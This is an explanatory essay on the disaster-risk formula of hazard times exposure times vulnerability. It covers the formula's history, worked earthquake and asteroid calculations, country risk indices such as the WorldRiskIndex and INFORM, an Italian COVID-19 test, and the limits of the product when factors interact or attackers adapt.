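# Risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, and when reducing vulnerability does more than removing hazards

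## What hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean, and where the formula came from

Disaster risk is the harm that a community can expect from events such as earthquakes, floods and epidemics. Researchers commonly break it into three factors: the hazard itself, the people and things within its reach (exposure), and how badly it would harm them (vulnerability). Many multiply the three, writing risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The formula grew out of work on local disasters in the 1970s, and some scholars of human extinction have since applied it to events that could end civilisation.

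Suppose an earthquake strikes two towns of 20,000 people each, equally far from the fault and on the same kind of ground. In the first, builders have tied walls and floors together with steel, and 20 people die. In the second, most families live in plain brick houses, and 2,000 die. A hazard is an event or process that can cause harm, described by how likely and how severe it is, and here it was the same for both towns. Exposure, meaning the people, property and systems that a hazard can reach, was also the same. The towns differed in vulnerability, which is how badly the exposed people, property and systems suffer when the hazard reaches them. In calculations, vulnerability is the fraction lost, here one inhabitant in a thousand in the first town and one in ten in the second. If the same earthquake had struck an empty desert, exposure would have been zero and there would have been no disaster.

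People continue to die or fall into financial ruin for months after an earthquake. The number depends on coping capacity, which is the skills, resources and institutions that let people limit harm and recover. Examples include neighbours with crowbars, a hospital with its own generator and a family's savings. Resilience is the broader term for a town's ability to withstand a shock, keep its essential functions going and recover.

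In everyday speech, people call nuclear war "a risk". A disaster researcher would call it a hazard and use "risk" for the harm that might come of it, as Nathaniel Cooke explains in an introduction to the field for effective altruists and forecasters. The distinction matters in practice because someone who thinks of an asteroid as the risk will think mainly of deflecting it, and may never ask how people would eat after an impact.

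### From Lisbon to the United Nations

The idea behind the formula is older than its terms. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Lisbon in 1755, Voltaire wrote a despairing poem about it. Rousseau replied in *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, dated 18 August 1756, that people had brought much of the loss on themselves. He wrote that it was "hardly nature" that had gathered twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in one place. He argued that residents would have fled at the first shock if they had lived further apart, and that many died going back for clothes, papers or money. He also thought a more scattered city might have lost nobody, which is hard to believe because Lisbon was a port in the path of a tsunami. A modern reader can see the crowding as exposure and the tall houses as vulnerability. But Rousseau was defending divine providence,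 and he also offered the consolation that some of the people under the rubble had escaped a slower and worse death.

Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner made the case with loss records in a short 1976 article in *Nature*, "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters". Over roughly the previous fifty years, large disasters had become more frequent and deaths per disaster had risen, with the heaviest tolls in poor countries. They knew of no change in geology or climate big enough to explain this, and concluded that people had become more vulnerable.

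That is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how completely it lists the other possible explanations. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues later granted, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, that some of the recorded increase in disasters may come from better reporting, or from governments that declare a disaster in the hope of foreign aid, but they judged the rise too fast for these to explain all of it. They also listed population growth among the social causes. However, more people in the same flood plain means more exposure, and a rising death toll alone does not show whether the population has grown or become more vulnerable.

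The formula took its official form in July 1979, three years after the *Nature* article, when the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought specialists in earthquakes, storms, floods and volcanoes to Geneva. One of their tasks was to resolve confusion over terms. According to UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1979), the office's own handbooks used "vulnerability" for the end result of the calculation, a hazard term multiplied by the probability of damage. E. M. Fournier d'Albe of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, called the end result "risk". He defined it as seismic hazard times vulnerability times value, with vulnerability as the proportion of the value that an earthquake would destroy. This is the three-factor product, with value in the place of exposure. The meeting proposed five terms that were closer to his usage than to the handbooks'.

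| Term in 1979 | Meaning | Usual name now |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | Probability that a potentially damaging natural phenomenon occurs in a given area within a set period | Hazard |
| Vulnerability | Degree of loss to an element at risk from a phenomenon of a given magnitude, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss) | Vulnerability |
| Elements at risk | The population, buildings, economic activities, public services and infrastructure in the area | Exposure |
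| Specific risk | Expected degree of loss from a particular phenomenon, as a function of hazard and vulnerability | No common equivalent |
| Risk | Expected deaths, injuries, property damage and economic disruption from a particular phenomenon | Risk |

The group's own formula has only two factors, specific risk and elements at risk, which are multiplied to give risk. The group defined specific risk just as "a function of" hazard and vulnerability, and an annex gives that function as a sum over every magnitude the phenomenon might reach. So the experts multiplied by exposure, but they did not claim that multiplying a single hazard value by a single vulnerability value would always give the right answer.

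They had also begun to ask which factor people can change. The report puts vulnerability at 100 per cent near a volcano capable of total devastation, with almost no way to lower it. The remaining option is to reduce the elements at risk, by keeping settlements out of the danger zone or evacuating them when an eruption threatens. Vulnerability to ash from the same volcano can be lowered, because a sloping roof sheds ash that would bring down a flat one. The report also points to "resistance", which includes the ability to stop destructive forces before one failure causes others. Later writers call such a chain of failures a cascade.

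### The pressure and release model

*At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003; first edition 1994) applies the word vulnerability only to people, whereas engineers at the Geneva meeting could treat it as a property of a wall. The book defines vulnerability as the characteristics of a person or group, and of their situation, that affect how well they can foresee, resist, cope with and recover from a natural hazard. For example, a landslide can destroy an executive's house in the canyons of Los Angeles as easily as a shack above Rio de Janeiro. The executive chose the canyon for the view, has insurance and can borrow, but the family in Rio lives on the slope to be near work and may lose its clothes, tools and all its capital, which leaves it more vulnerable to the next slide.

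They condense this into R = H × V, which they call a "pseudo-equation". V includes exposure, since it covers both the number of people in the way of the hazard and their differing degrees of vulnerability. The multiplication sign mainly means that a disaster requires both a hazard and people vulnerable to it.

The book's main tool is a diagram, the "pressure and release" model, which shows people squeezed between a hazard on one side and a three-stage chain of social causes on the other. Root causes are large and often distant structures, such as a system of land ownership or a colonial history, that determine who gets resources. Dynamic pressures are more recent and local processes, such as rapid urban growth, through which those structures endanger people. Unsafe conditions are the specific forms that danger takes, such as a house that cannot withstand shaking. Undoing links in this chain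 releases the pressure.

Wisner and colleagues tell a story from India that runs through all three, although they do not attach the stage names to it:

1. The root cause is a rural society that already shared out assets and income unequally.
2. The dynamic pressure is the Green Revolution, the spread of new grain varieties. Better-off farmers gained, while poorer people lost the use of common land and came to depend on farm wages that a drought or flood could cut off. Some left for the cities.
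3. The unsafe condition is the poorly built housing in which such migrants lived as urban squatters.

Wisner and colleagues write that many thousands of these people died in the 2001 earthquake in Bhuj, Gujarat. Each step is plausible, but the passage gives no count of how many of the dead had come to the city by this route. The further back a cause lies in the chain, the harder it is to say how many lives changing it would have saved.

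The first two stages, root causes and dynamic pressures, differ mainly in age. Wisner and colleagues count the Spanish decision in 1521 to build what became Mexico City on a drained lake bed as a root cause, and the city's recent growth as a dynamic pressure. Engineering X's *A comparative study of fire risk emergence in informal settlements*, which adapts the model to Dhaka and Cape Town, adds a loop to the chain, in which a fire destroys a household's assets, the household falls back on more dangerous sources of energy, and another fire becomes more likely.

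The model is also a political argument. *At Risk* contends that governments prefer technical measures against the hazard because deeper remedies, such as land reform, change who holds power. That may well be right, but it is also a reason to expect those remedies to be slow, and a family in a brick house may need a steel tie in the wall well before any land reform.

### Are disasters natural?

Disaster researchers commonly say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster, a saying that comes from this work. On this view, an earthquake is natural, but the deaths result from where people live, what they live in and who helps them. *At Risk* gives the example of the 1976 Guatemalan earthquake, which a journalist called a "class-quake". Slum dwellers in the capital and Mayan villagers died at the highest rates, while the middle class lived in better-protected houses on safer ground.

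Famine is a larger example. Wisner and colleagues attribute 86.9 per cent of the twentieth century's deaths from natural hazards to famine and drought. Because governments conceal famines, they raised the recorded death toll from slow-onset disasters from about 18 million to 70 million. With the official figure, the share would be about 63 per cent. Much of the increase comes from the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which may have killed 30 million people and which the official databases omit. It followed the Great Leap Forward, so few would blame it on the weather alone.

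The slogan has had less effect on how researchers write. Chmutina and von Meding (2019), in *A Dilemma of Language*, searched six disaster journals and kept 589 articles that dealt with human vulnerability but still used the phrase "natural disaster". In 522 of them, they found no sign that the authors had considered what the phrase implies. Another 59 used it to distinguish floods and earthquakes from, say, nuclear accidents, and 13 used it to criticise it. Some articles fell into more than one category. The sample included only articles that contained the phrase, so it can't show how many researchers avoid it.

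Chmutina and von Meding object to the phrase because it lets those who permit bad planning and weak regulation blame nature. Defenders reply that it is convenient, that everyone understands it, and that nobody has shown it does any harm. The 589 articles provide no evidence of harm either way, because they record how the phrase is used and not its effect on policy.

Another claim in the same paper, that people cannot prevent a hazard but can prevent a disaster, matters more for the formula. This is true of earthquakes. It is less true of floods, which people can make worse by felling a forest upstream, and it is false of a war or an engineered pathogen, because people cause these hazards and could choose not to.

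### The definitions in use today

The United Nations defined its current terms in a 2016 report, which the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. A hazard can now be a human activity as well as a natural process, although the definition excludes armed conflict. Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in places prone to hazards. Coping capacity is the ability to manage adverse conditions, risk or disasters with available skills and resources. *Vulnerability* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. Disaster risk is the potential loss, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity", but the definition doesn't specify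 how to combine these factors.

Climate scientists have arrived at much the same list. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) included a chapter on exposure and vulnerability, *Determinants of risk* (Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues, 2012), in its 2012 report on extreme events. The panel now defines risk broadly, as the "potential for adverse consequences". In its sixth assessment, whose volume on impacts appeared in 2022, it added a fourth factor, response, because measures against climate change can fail or do damage of their own, as when a sea wall diverts water into the next village.

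Cooke also lists response, in the narrower sense of what people do just before, during and just after the event, and gives one version of the formula that divides by capacity and also multiplies by response. Cooke warns against putting numbers into it. One reason for caution is that if vulnerability is the fraction of people who die, good rescue work has already lowered it, so dividing by capacity would count that work twice.

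### From towns to the whole of humanity

In *At Risk*, Wisner and colleagues exclude mass extinctions as beyond the scale of human systems, and nuclear war because people cause it directly. They touch on the great pandemics mainly to show the limits of their approach, since the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–19 seem to have killed people largely regardless of social group. Vulnerability can also explain little about who dies in a local disaster. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos in Cameroon killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike.

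A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10 per cent or more, or does comparable harm worldwide. The 1918–19 influenza would not qualify by its death toll. *At Risk* puts the toll at 22 million, a little over 1 per cent of the people then alive, and even estimates several times higher are below 10 per cent.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a future in which people survive but civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophe need not be existential, because the survivors might rebuild.

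An existential hazard is a hazard severe enough to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, such as an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, whatever they had built or stored. A failed harvest is not an existential hazard, but some scholars have turned to the formula because they think a lesser shock like this could also cause an existential catastrophe if the world were fragile enough.

If risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, people can lower it by reducing any of the three, and they would eliminate it by reducing any one to zero. They rarely have the money or time to work on all three at once, so they usually have to choose which to reduce.

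## How risk is calculated from the three factors

Take a city of 100,000 people where a strong earthquake has one chance in a hundred of striking in any given year and would kill 2 per cent of the inhabitants. The hazard is the yearly probability, 0.01. Exposure is 100,000 people, and vulnerability is the fraction who would die, 0.02. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss:

0.01 × 100,000 × 0.02 = 20 deaths a year

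Expected loss is an average over a very long time. The earthquake kills nobody in about 99 years out of 100 and 2,000 people in the remaining year, which averages to about 20 deaths a year. A planner can use this average to compare the earthquake with, say, road accidents that kill 20 people every year. But the average doesn't show that the earthquake would overwhelm hospitals that can handle the accidents.

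Halving any one factor halves the expected loss to 10 deaths a year, but the frequency and size of the disasters depend on which factor is halved. If the earthquake came half as often, it would still kill 2,000 people, about once every two centuries. If half the inhabitants moved out of reach, or if builders strengthened the houses so that 1 per cent of people died instead of 2, the earthquake would kill 1,000 people about once a century. Halving all three factors lowers the expected loss to 2.5 deaths a year. The first halving saves 10 lives a year, the second 5 and the third 2.5, whatever the order. The factor that costs least to halve will vary from city to city.

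Because the three factors are multiplied rather than added, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. People can sometimes reduce exposure to zero, for instance by clearing a valley before a dam fails. Vulnerability rarely reaches zero, since even a very well-built city has some loose masonry.

### From one earthquake to many

A house that withstands moderate earthquake shaking may collapse in strong shaking, so engineers describe vulnerability with a damage curve rather than a single number. The curve gives the fraction of what is exposed that is lost at each severity of the hazard. It usually stays near zero while the shaking is weak, rises steeply once walls begin to fail, and flattens when most of what can collapse has collapsed.

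With a damage curve, the calculation becomes a sum over all severities:

R = Σ p(s) × E × V(s)

Here s is the severity, p(s) is how often an event of that severity occurs in a year, E is exposure and V(s) is the fraction lost, read off the damage curve. If severity varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum. A stronger earthquake may also reach more towns, so E can depend on s too.

Suppose the city faces three kinds of earthquake, and compare its present buildings with better ones:

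| Earthquake | Yearly frequency | Fraction killed now | Deaths a year now | Fraction killed with better buildings | Deaths a year with better buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Extreme | 0.001 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 | 20 |
| All | | | 51 | | 25 |

The strong earthquake, the only one in the first calculation, accounts for less than half of the risk. Replacing the sum with a calculation that uses one typical value of vulnerability would give a badly wrong result. The plain average of the three fractions killed is about 0.107. Multiplying it by the total frequency of 0.111 and by 100,000 people gives nearly 1,200 deaths a year, more than twenty times too many. Using the fraction killed in the most common earthquake instead gives about one death a year, which is far too few.

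Better buildings cut the total by slightly more than half. Halving the frequency of every kind of earthquake would cut it by about as much, but nobody knows how to do that. Better buildings prevent all the deaths in moderate earthquakes and three quarters of those in strong ones, but only a third of those in the extreme earthquake. The extreme earthquake, which has roughly an 8 per cent chance of occurring during an eighty-year life, therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the remaining total, up from 59 per cent before the rebuilding.

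These numbers are invented, and another programme could have the opposite pattern. For example, a shelter that people need only in the worst shaking would not reduce deaths in the first row of the table but would greatly reduce them in the third. The third row also tends to have the weakest evidence, because few places have reliable records long enough to show how often a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake comes. If the true frequency were 0.002 a year, the expected loss in the rebuilt city would be 45 deaths a year instead of 25.

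### Damage curves for an asteroid

The same formula works for an event that no modern city has suffered. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017), in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, wrote the risk from an asteroid as

R = P × ψ × V(S)

where P is the probability of impact, ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the population exposed, and V(S) is the fraction killed at severity S. Astronomers already had two scales for rating a threatening asteroid, called Torino and Palermo, but both rely on the energy of the impact and its probability. On either scale, an asteroid bound for an empty desert can get the same rating as one bound for a capital.

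Their software, ARMOR, starts from a map of the world's population in squares 4.6 kilometres across. For a given impact it works out how severe seven effects would be in each square: wind, the pressure of the shock wave, heat, ground shaking, falling debris, the crater itself and tsunamis. It then reads the fraction killed off a damage curve for each effect. Most of the curves have the form

V(S) = a / (1 + e^(b(S + c)))

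which makes an S shape. The constant a is the ceiling, b sets how steep the climb is, and c fixes the severity at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. For wind, the central version of the curve has about 3 per cent of people dying in a gust of 50 metres a second, half dying at 112 and nearly 90 per cent at 150.

Adding the fractions of people killed by each of the seven effects would count some people more than once, so Rumpf and colleagues multiply the chances of surviving each effect instead. If wind kills 20 per cent of people in a square and heat kills 10 per cent, the fraction who survive both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the combined vulnerability is 28 per cent. This treats surviving the wind and surviving the heat as independent, although a person in a solid building is better protected against both.

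The curves look more exact than the evidence justifies. For wind, the team used the scale that American meteorologists use for tornadoes and assumed how many people each category would hit and kill. They assumed that in the weakest tornadoes, flying objects or falls would injure 1 per cent of the people outdoors, and that 2 per cent of the injured would die. They estimated that 22 per cent of people are outdoors at any moment, from Western surveys of how people spend their day and a guess that people elsewhere spend twice as long outside.

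They checked the results against real tornadoes. In the part of Joplin, Missouri, where the 2011 tornado was of medium strength, about 2.1 per cent of people died. Studies suggested that warnings cut deaths about threefold, and an unforeseen asteroid would come without warning. They also assumed that American houses protect people one and a half times as well as the world average. Adjusting for both factors raises the death rate to about 9.5 per cent, close to the 10 per cent they had assumed for winds of that strength. The match is less convincing because the housing factor is itself an assumption.

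They then simulated direct hits on Berlin (metropolitan population 6.0 million) and London (13.9 million) by asteroids 50 and 200 metres across. The smaller asteroid explodes in the air and the larger one reaches the ground.

| City | Asteroid | Deaths if it hits | Change with the most and least favourable curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 50 m | 1.18 million | −34% to +36% |
| Berlin | 200 m | 3.51 million | −4% to +5% |
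| London | 50 m | 2.82 million | −32% to +32% |
| London | 200 m | 8.76 million | −6% to +8% |

The last column shows that vulnerability matters more for the smaller explosion. That explosion leaves many people on the steep part of the damage curve, where a small shift in the curve changes the number of deaths a lot. The larger impact pushes so many people to the top of the curve that shifting it makes little difference. The team varied the curves to represent their own uncertainty, but strengthening buildings would also shift a curve, and it too would make little difference in the larger impact. The percentages leave out uncertainty about how severe the wind and heat would be, which may be large.

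People could do something about the heat. In the central case, only the 47 per cent of people who are outdoors or behind a window can die of it. If everybody were indoors, that share would fall to 25 per cent. A warning to go inside would therefore lower vulnerability without changing the asteroid, and a warning to keep away from windows would lower it further.

Moving the impact site changes the result even more. A 200-metre asteroid that strikes the shore at Rio de Janeiro kills 7.6 million people in the simulation. The same asteroid kills 2.4 million if it lands 10 kilometres out to sea, and about 30,000 at 100 kilometres, because the wind, heat and pressure fade with distance. Deaths then rise to about 50,000 at 130 kilometres, where the sea is deep enough for a large tsunami. Closer to shore, the shallow water of the continental shelf keeps the waves small.

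All these figures are deaths if the asteroid hits, which is exposure times vulnerability. The risk is that number multiplied by P, the factor that deflecting an asteroid would lower. Rumpf and colleagues cite estimates that a 200-metre asteroid strikes the Earth about once in 40,000 years and a 50-metre one about once in 850, which makes the smaller kind about 47 times as common. A direct hit on Berlin or London by a 50-metre asteroid would kill about a third as many people, so such hits contribute roughly fifteen times as much to either city's expected deaths. In the earthquake example, by contrast, the rarest event contributed most. Whether large or small events contribute more depends on whether deaths rise faster than frequency falls as size increases, so one has to calculate the full sum to find out.

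### Scores for whole countries

Governments and aid organisations often want to compare countries, but few countries have damage curves for every hazard, so index makers use scores instead. The WorldRiskIndex comes from Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft, an alliance of German aid organisations, and a research institute at Ruhr University Bochum. According to the *WorldRiskReport 2026* (Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft, 2026), it covers 193 countries and draws on 100 indicators. Its two parts are exposure and vulnerability. Exposure measures how far earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones, droughts and sea-level rise affect the population, so it includes the hazard. Vulnerability covers how susceptible a society is, how well it can cope during and just after a disaster, and how well it can adapt over the long term.

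The index is the geometric mean of the exposure and vulnerability scores, which is the square root of their product. Angelo's *PHL tops global disaster risk index for 17th year* gives the Philippines' 2025 scores as 39.99 for exposure and 54.20 for vulnerability. The result is 46.56, the highest in the world that year. The Philippines came first again in 2026 with 46.69, ahead of India with 44.97 and Indonesia with 44.63, according to Xinhua's *Philippines tops global disaster-risk ranking* (2026). Because the two scores are multiplied, the most vulnerable continent does not necessarily have the highest overall risk. Africa had the highest vulnerability in the 2025 edition, but the hotspots of overall risk were in Asia and the Americas, according to ReliefWeb's summary, *The WorldRiskReport 2025* (2025).

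Although the index resembles the risk formula, its value of 46.69 has no units and cannot be converted into expected deaths or dollars lost a year. The index also does not change in proportion to vulnerability. If the Philippines halved its vulnerability score, its index would fall by 29 per cent, because the index is calculated with a square root, whereas halving the fraction of people killed at every hazard severity would halve expected deaths.

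The zero point of a score is also set by convention, and moving it can change how countries rank. Suppose country A scores 2 for exposure and 8 for vulnerability, and country B scores 4 and 5. The products are 16 and 20, so B ranks as riskier. If the index makers start the exposure scale two points lower, every country's exposure score rises by 2. The products become 32 and 30, and A now ranks as riskier, although nothing in either country has changed. Taking a root of the products does not help, because it keeps them in the same order. Expected loss avoids the problem because its zeros stand for real conditions, either no people in reach or nobody killed.

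The 2021 edition of the WorldRiskIndex multiplied exposure by vulnerability and divided by 100, which gave the Philippines a score of 21.39. *WorldRiskReport 2022* (2022), the first edition with a completely revised model, took the square root of the product instead, and the Philippines scored 46.82. Nearly all of that increase comes from the square root, since the 2021 exposure and vulnerability scores would have given 46.25 under the new formula. India rose from 90th place to second in the same revision. Taking a square root cannot change a ranking, so India's rise must come from the new indicators and scoring, and it is not good evidence that the danger to Indians changed.

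The 2026 edition's separate storm ranking puts the Philippines, Mexico and Madagascar at the top. The publishers' press release, APA-OTS's *WeltRisikoBericht 2026* (2026), places 123 of the 193 countries in the group that storms hardly threaten. It also cites Japan and the United States as proof that high exposure need not end in disaster, because early warning, building standards and stable institutions leave them with a fraction of the risk of similarly exposed countries. The index can't establish whether that is true, because its formula lowers a country's score for lower vulnerability whether or not those measures have saved anyone. Death tolls from comparable storms would be better evidence.

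INFORM, a partnership of the European Commission, UN agencies and humanitarian organisations, publishes a second index for 191 countries. It estimates the risk of a humanitarian crisis that overwhelms a country's capacity to respond, and counts armed conflict among the hazards. Its three parts are hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. Each gets a score from 0 to 10, and the index is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Halving one score therefore lowers the index by about 21 per cent.

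*JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) examines how the index's scores fit together. INFORM's developers sometimes reverse the scores before taking a geometric mean and then reverse the result, so that a high score on one danger counts for more. On a scale of 0 to 10, scores of 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3 and an ordinary average of 5, but reversing them first gives 7. (The real procedure also adds a constant to avoid zeros.) The auditors found that several natural-hazard indicators had little connection with the final index, so a country's floods and droughts may barely show in its score. Countries' scores and risk classes changed little under other weights and aggregation formulas. The auditors work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which is also the scientific lead for INFORM.

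The Philippines does much better here. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (May 2026) gave its score as 5.3 out of 10, a "medium" risk. The two indices do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. DKKV's *New INFORM Risk Index published* noted that the worst-placed countries in INFORM's results tend to have conflict, widespread poverty and weak states. INFORM's *Results and data*, which describes the second edition of 2025, places 11 of the 16 highest-risk countries in Africa. It also reports that coping capacity improved worldwide over ten years, but that growing exposure and vulnerability more than cancelled the gain.

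### Adding or multiplying: Italy's first COVID-19 wave

The first wave of COVID-19 hit Italy's twenty regions very unequally, which let Pluchino, Biondo and colleagues (2020) test whether multiplying scores predicts harm better than adding them when only scores are available. Their paper, *A Novel Methodology for Epidemic Risk Assessment of COVID-19 outbreak*, gave each region six scores between 0 and 1. Three represented hazard, meaning how easily the virus would spread: commuting, the share of homes that are not detached houses, and hospital beds per head. The other three represented vulnerability: air pollution, cold winters, and the share of people over 60. Exposure was the region's population.

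One version of their model added all six scores and multiplied the sum by population. The other added the three hazard scores and the three vulnerability scores separately, then multiplied the two sums together and by population. They ran each version with equal weights on the scores and again with weights fitted to the data, then compared the results with the regions' actual figures for 2 April 2020, near the peak. An error of 0 in the table means a perfect match.

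| Outcome | Adding, equal weights | Multiplying, equal weights | Adding, fitted weights | Multiplying, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.357 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| Deaths | 0.505 | 0.338 | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| Patients in intensive care | 0.280 | 0.151 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

Multiplying the factors gave a lower error every time. With equal weights, it cut the error by a third to a half, and both versions did better than population alone, which had an error of 0.715 for deaths. Multiplying had only a small advantage once the team fitted the weights.

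How much this supports the risk formula depends heavily on Lombardy, which had 7,960 of the country's roughly 13,900 deaths by that date. The error measure squares each region's prediction error and compares these with the squared deaths, more than nine-tenths of which come from Lombardy. A model that gets Lombardy roughly right will therefore score well almost regardless of how it does on the other nineteen regions. Multiplying the factors helps with Lombardy in particular because it widens the lead of any region that scores high on both hazard and vulnerability. On the team's data, Lombardy's risk is about three times that of Lazio, the region around Rome, when the factors are added and about five times when they are multiplied. Lombardy actually had 13 times as many cases as Lazio and 43 times as many deaths.

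An earlier start in Lombardy could instead explain the gap. Pluchino and colleagues argue that the outbreak began in both regions at almost the same time, because doctors in Rome confirmed the infection in two tourists at the end of January. But they also cite research that found more than 1,000 infected people in Lombardy in the second half of that month. In an epidemic that doubles every few days, a head start of that size could matter more than commuting or cold weather.

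The test had other limits. Both versions multiply by population, so the comparison can't show whether exposure should be multiplied or added. The team chose the indicators during the outbreak, partly because they differed between regions, so the good match was not predicted in advance. The fitted weights are also unstable, as the team acknowledges. In the multiplying version, commuting has a weight of 0.33 when the target is cases and −0.10 when it is deaths, which would imply that more commuting reduces deaths.

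Deciding which factor an indicator belongs to also took judgement. Pluchino and colleagues counted hospital beds towards the hazard because patients can infect one another in hospital, so a region with more beds per head gets a higher risk score. INFORM counts access to health care as part of coping capacity, so better access lowers a country's risk score.

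## When the factors depend on one another

Suppose that storms strike two coastal districts only during the six-month wet season. In both districts, farm workers spend six months of the year in tents, which a storm would destroy, and the other six in concrete houses, which would survive. Let hazard be 1 in wet months and 0 in dry ones, and let vulnerability be 1 in tents and 0 in houses. Each score averages 0.5 over the year, so multiplying the averages gives both districts a risk of 0.25. But if the workers in one district live in tents during the wet season, both scores are 1 for half the year and the true risk is 0.5. If the workers in the other district live in tents during the dry season, one of the two scores is always 0, so the true risk is 0.

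The full calculation has an extra term:

average of (H × V) = (average of H) × (average of V) + covariance of H and V

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is +0.25 in one district and −0.25 in the other, and nobody could calculate either value from the averages alone.

A damage curve accounts for one such link by letting vulnerability vary with the severity of the event, but there are others. For example, families who clear a hillside to build on it make a landslide more likely, and their houses may also be the flimsiest in the city. If so, an analyst who multiplies the city's average landslide hazard by the average weakness of its houses will underestimate the deaths. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the risk for each hillside separately and adding up the results, which uses the same formula but requires more data.

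Feedback is harder to deal with, because an attempt to reduce one factor changes another. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts that analysts can multiply probabilities that already allow for one another, such as the chance that a levee fails given a flood of a certain height. But it finds no such simple way to represent feedbacks. For terrorism, where the factors are rarely independent and feedbacks exist, it judges the simple product "not an adequate calculation tool".

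### Attackers who choose their target

The product that the committee rejected is Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Threat corresponds to the likelihood of a hazard. The other two terms together cover what disaster researchers divide into exposure and vulnerability. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, presents the product as a widely used way to combine the three terms.

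The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the product ignores correlations between its terms, and that the terms themselves are subjective and ambiguous. He also pointed out that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. For example, if two bridges lead to a hospital and either is enough, losing one does little harm but losing both does a great deal, so the risk to the pair is not the sum of two separate risks. The scores show where risk is high, but an official cannot divide a budget using them alone, because a high risk may be very expensive to reduce and a moderate one cheap.

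Cox mainly objected that the formula assigns a probability to an attacker's choice instead of modelling how the attacker chooses. He recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and picking the defence that leaves the defender best off.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) described an attacker who can carry out plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so B looks like the obvious choice, and a conventional analysis would put the whole budget into defending B.

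But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, and if so, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses plan A.

| What happens | Probability | Deaths, no defence | Deaths, only B defended | Deaths, both defended lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B would work, so the attacker uses it | 0.60 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
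| B would fail, and A succeeds | 0.12 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| B would fail, and so does A | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected deaths | | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only B saves 540,000 lives in expectation, and splitting the defence saves 576,000. If the attacker could not investigate, splitting would save only 480,000, so defending only B would be better. The attacker's research adds 96,000 to the number of lives that splitting saves, because it leads to attacks on A, which have zero probability in the conventional analysis. It adds nothing to the number that defending only B saves, because defending B saves no one when the attacker targets A.

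The result depends on the numbers. Concentrating on B would again be the right choice if plan A had less than about a 19 per cent chance of success, or if the attacker's research were too weak to make A look better than B. Brown and Cox make the same point about weak research, and they argue that the defender can't choose well without asking what the attacker might learn.

In this example the defences don't affect the attacker's choice, because the attacker cares about success and not about the number of deaths. Suppose instead that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defences. If the defender protects only B, an attack there kills at most 100,000 people, while an attack on A kills 300,000 on average, so the attacker always chooses A. Protecting only B now leaves 300,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 with the split. Lowering B's vulnerability has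 raised the threat to A. The same could happen with any adversary that adapts, including an AI system.

Brown and Cox also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans fully, but their numbers don't support this. They reason that the attacker will then sometimes find that neither plan works and not attack. This does make attacks rarer, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, and the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the attacker can investigate nothing.

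Another of their examples, also with invented figures, concerns past attacks. The defender has records of how often two types of attack succeeded, but doesn't know that some attackers were elite and others ordinary.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
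| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is the easier attack for both groups, but its combined success rate is low because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts. The defender, who sees only the bottom row, therefore concludes that type A is the greater danger. If better defences against A pushed every attacker towards B, and each group kept its success rate for B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 to 49 per cent. Most of that rise depends on the results of 11 elite attacks, which may have been the easiest opportunities. Even so, the defender could not tell from the combined record that a rise was possible.

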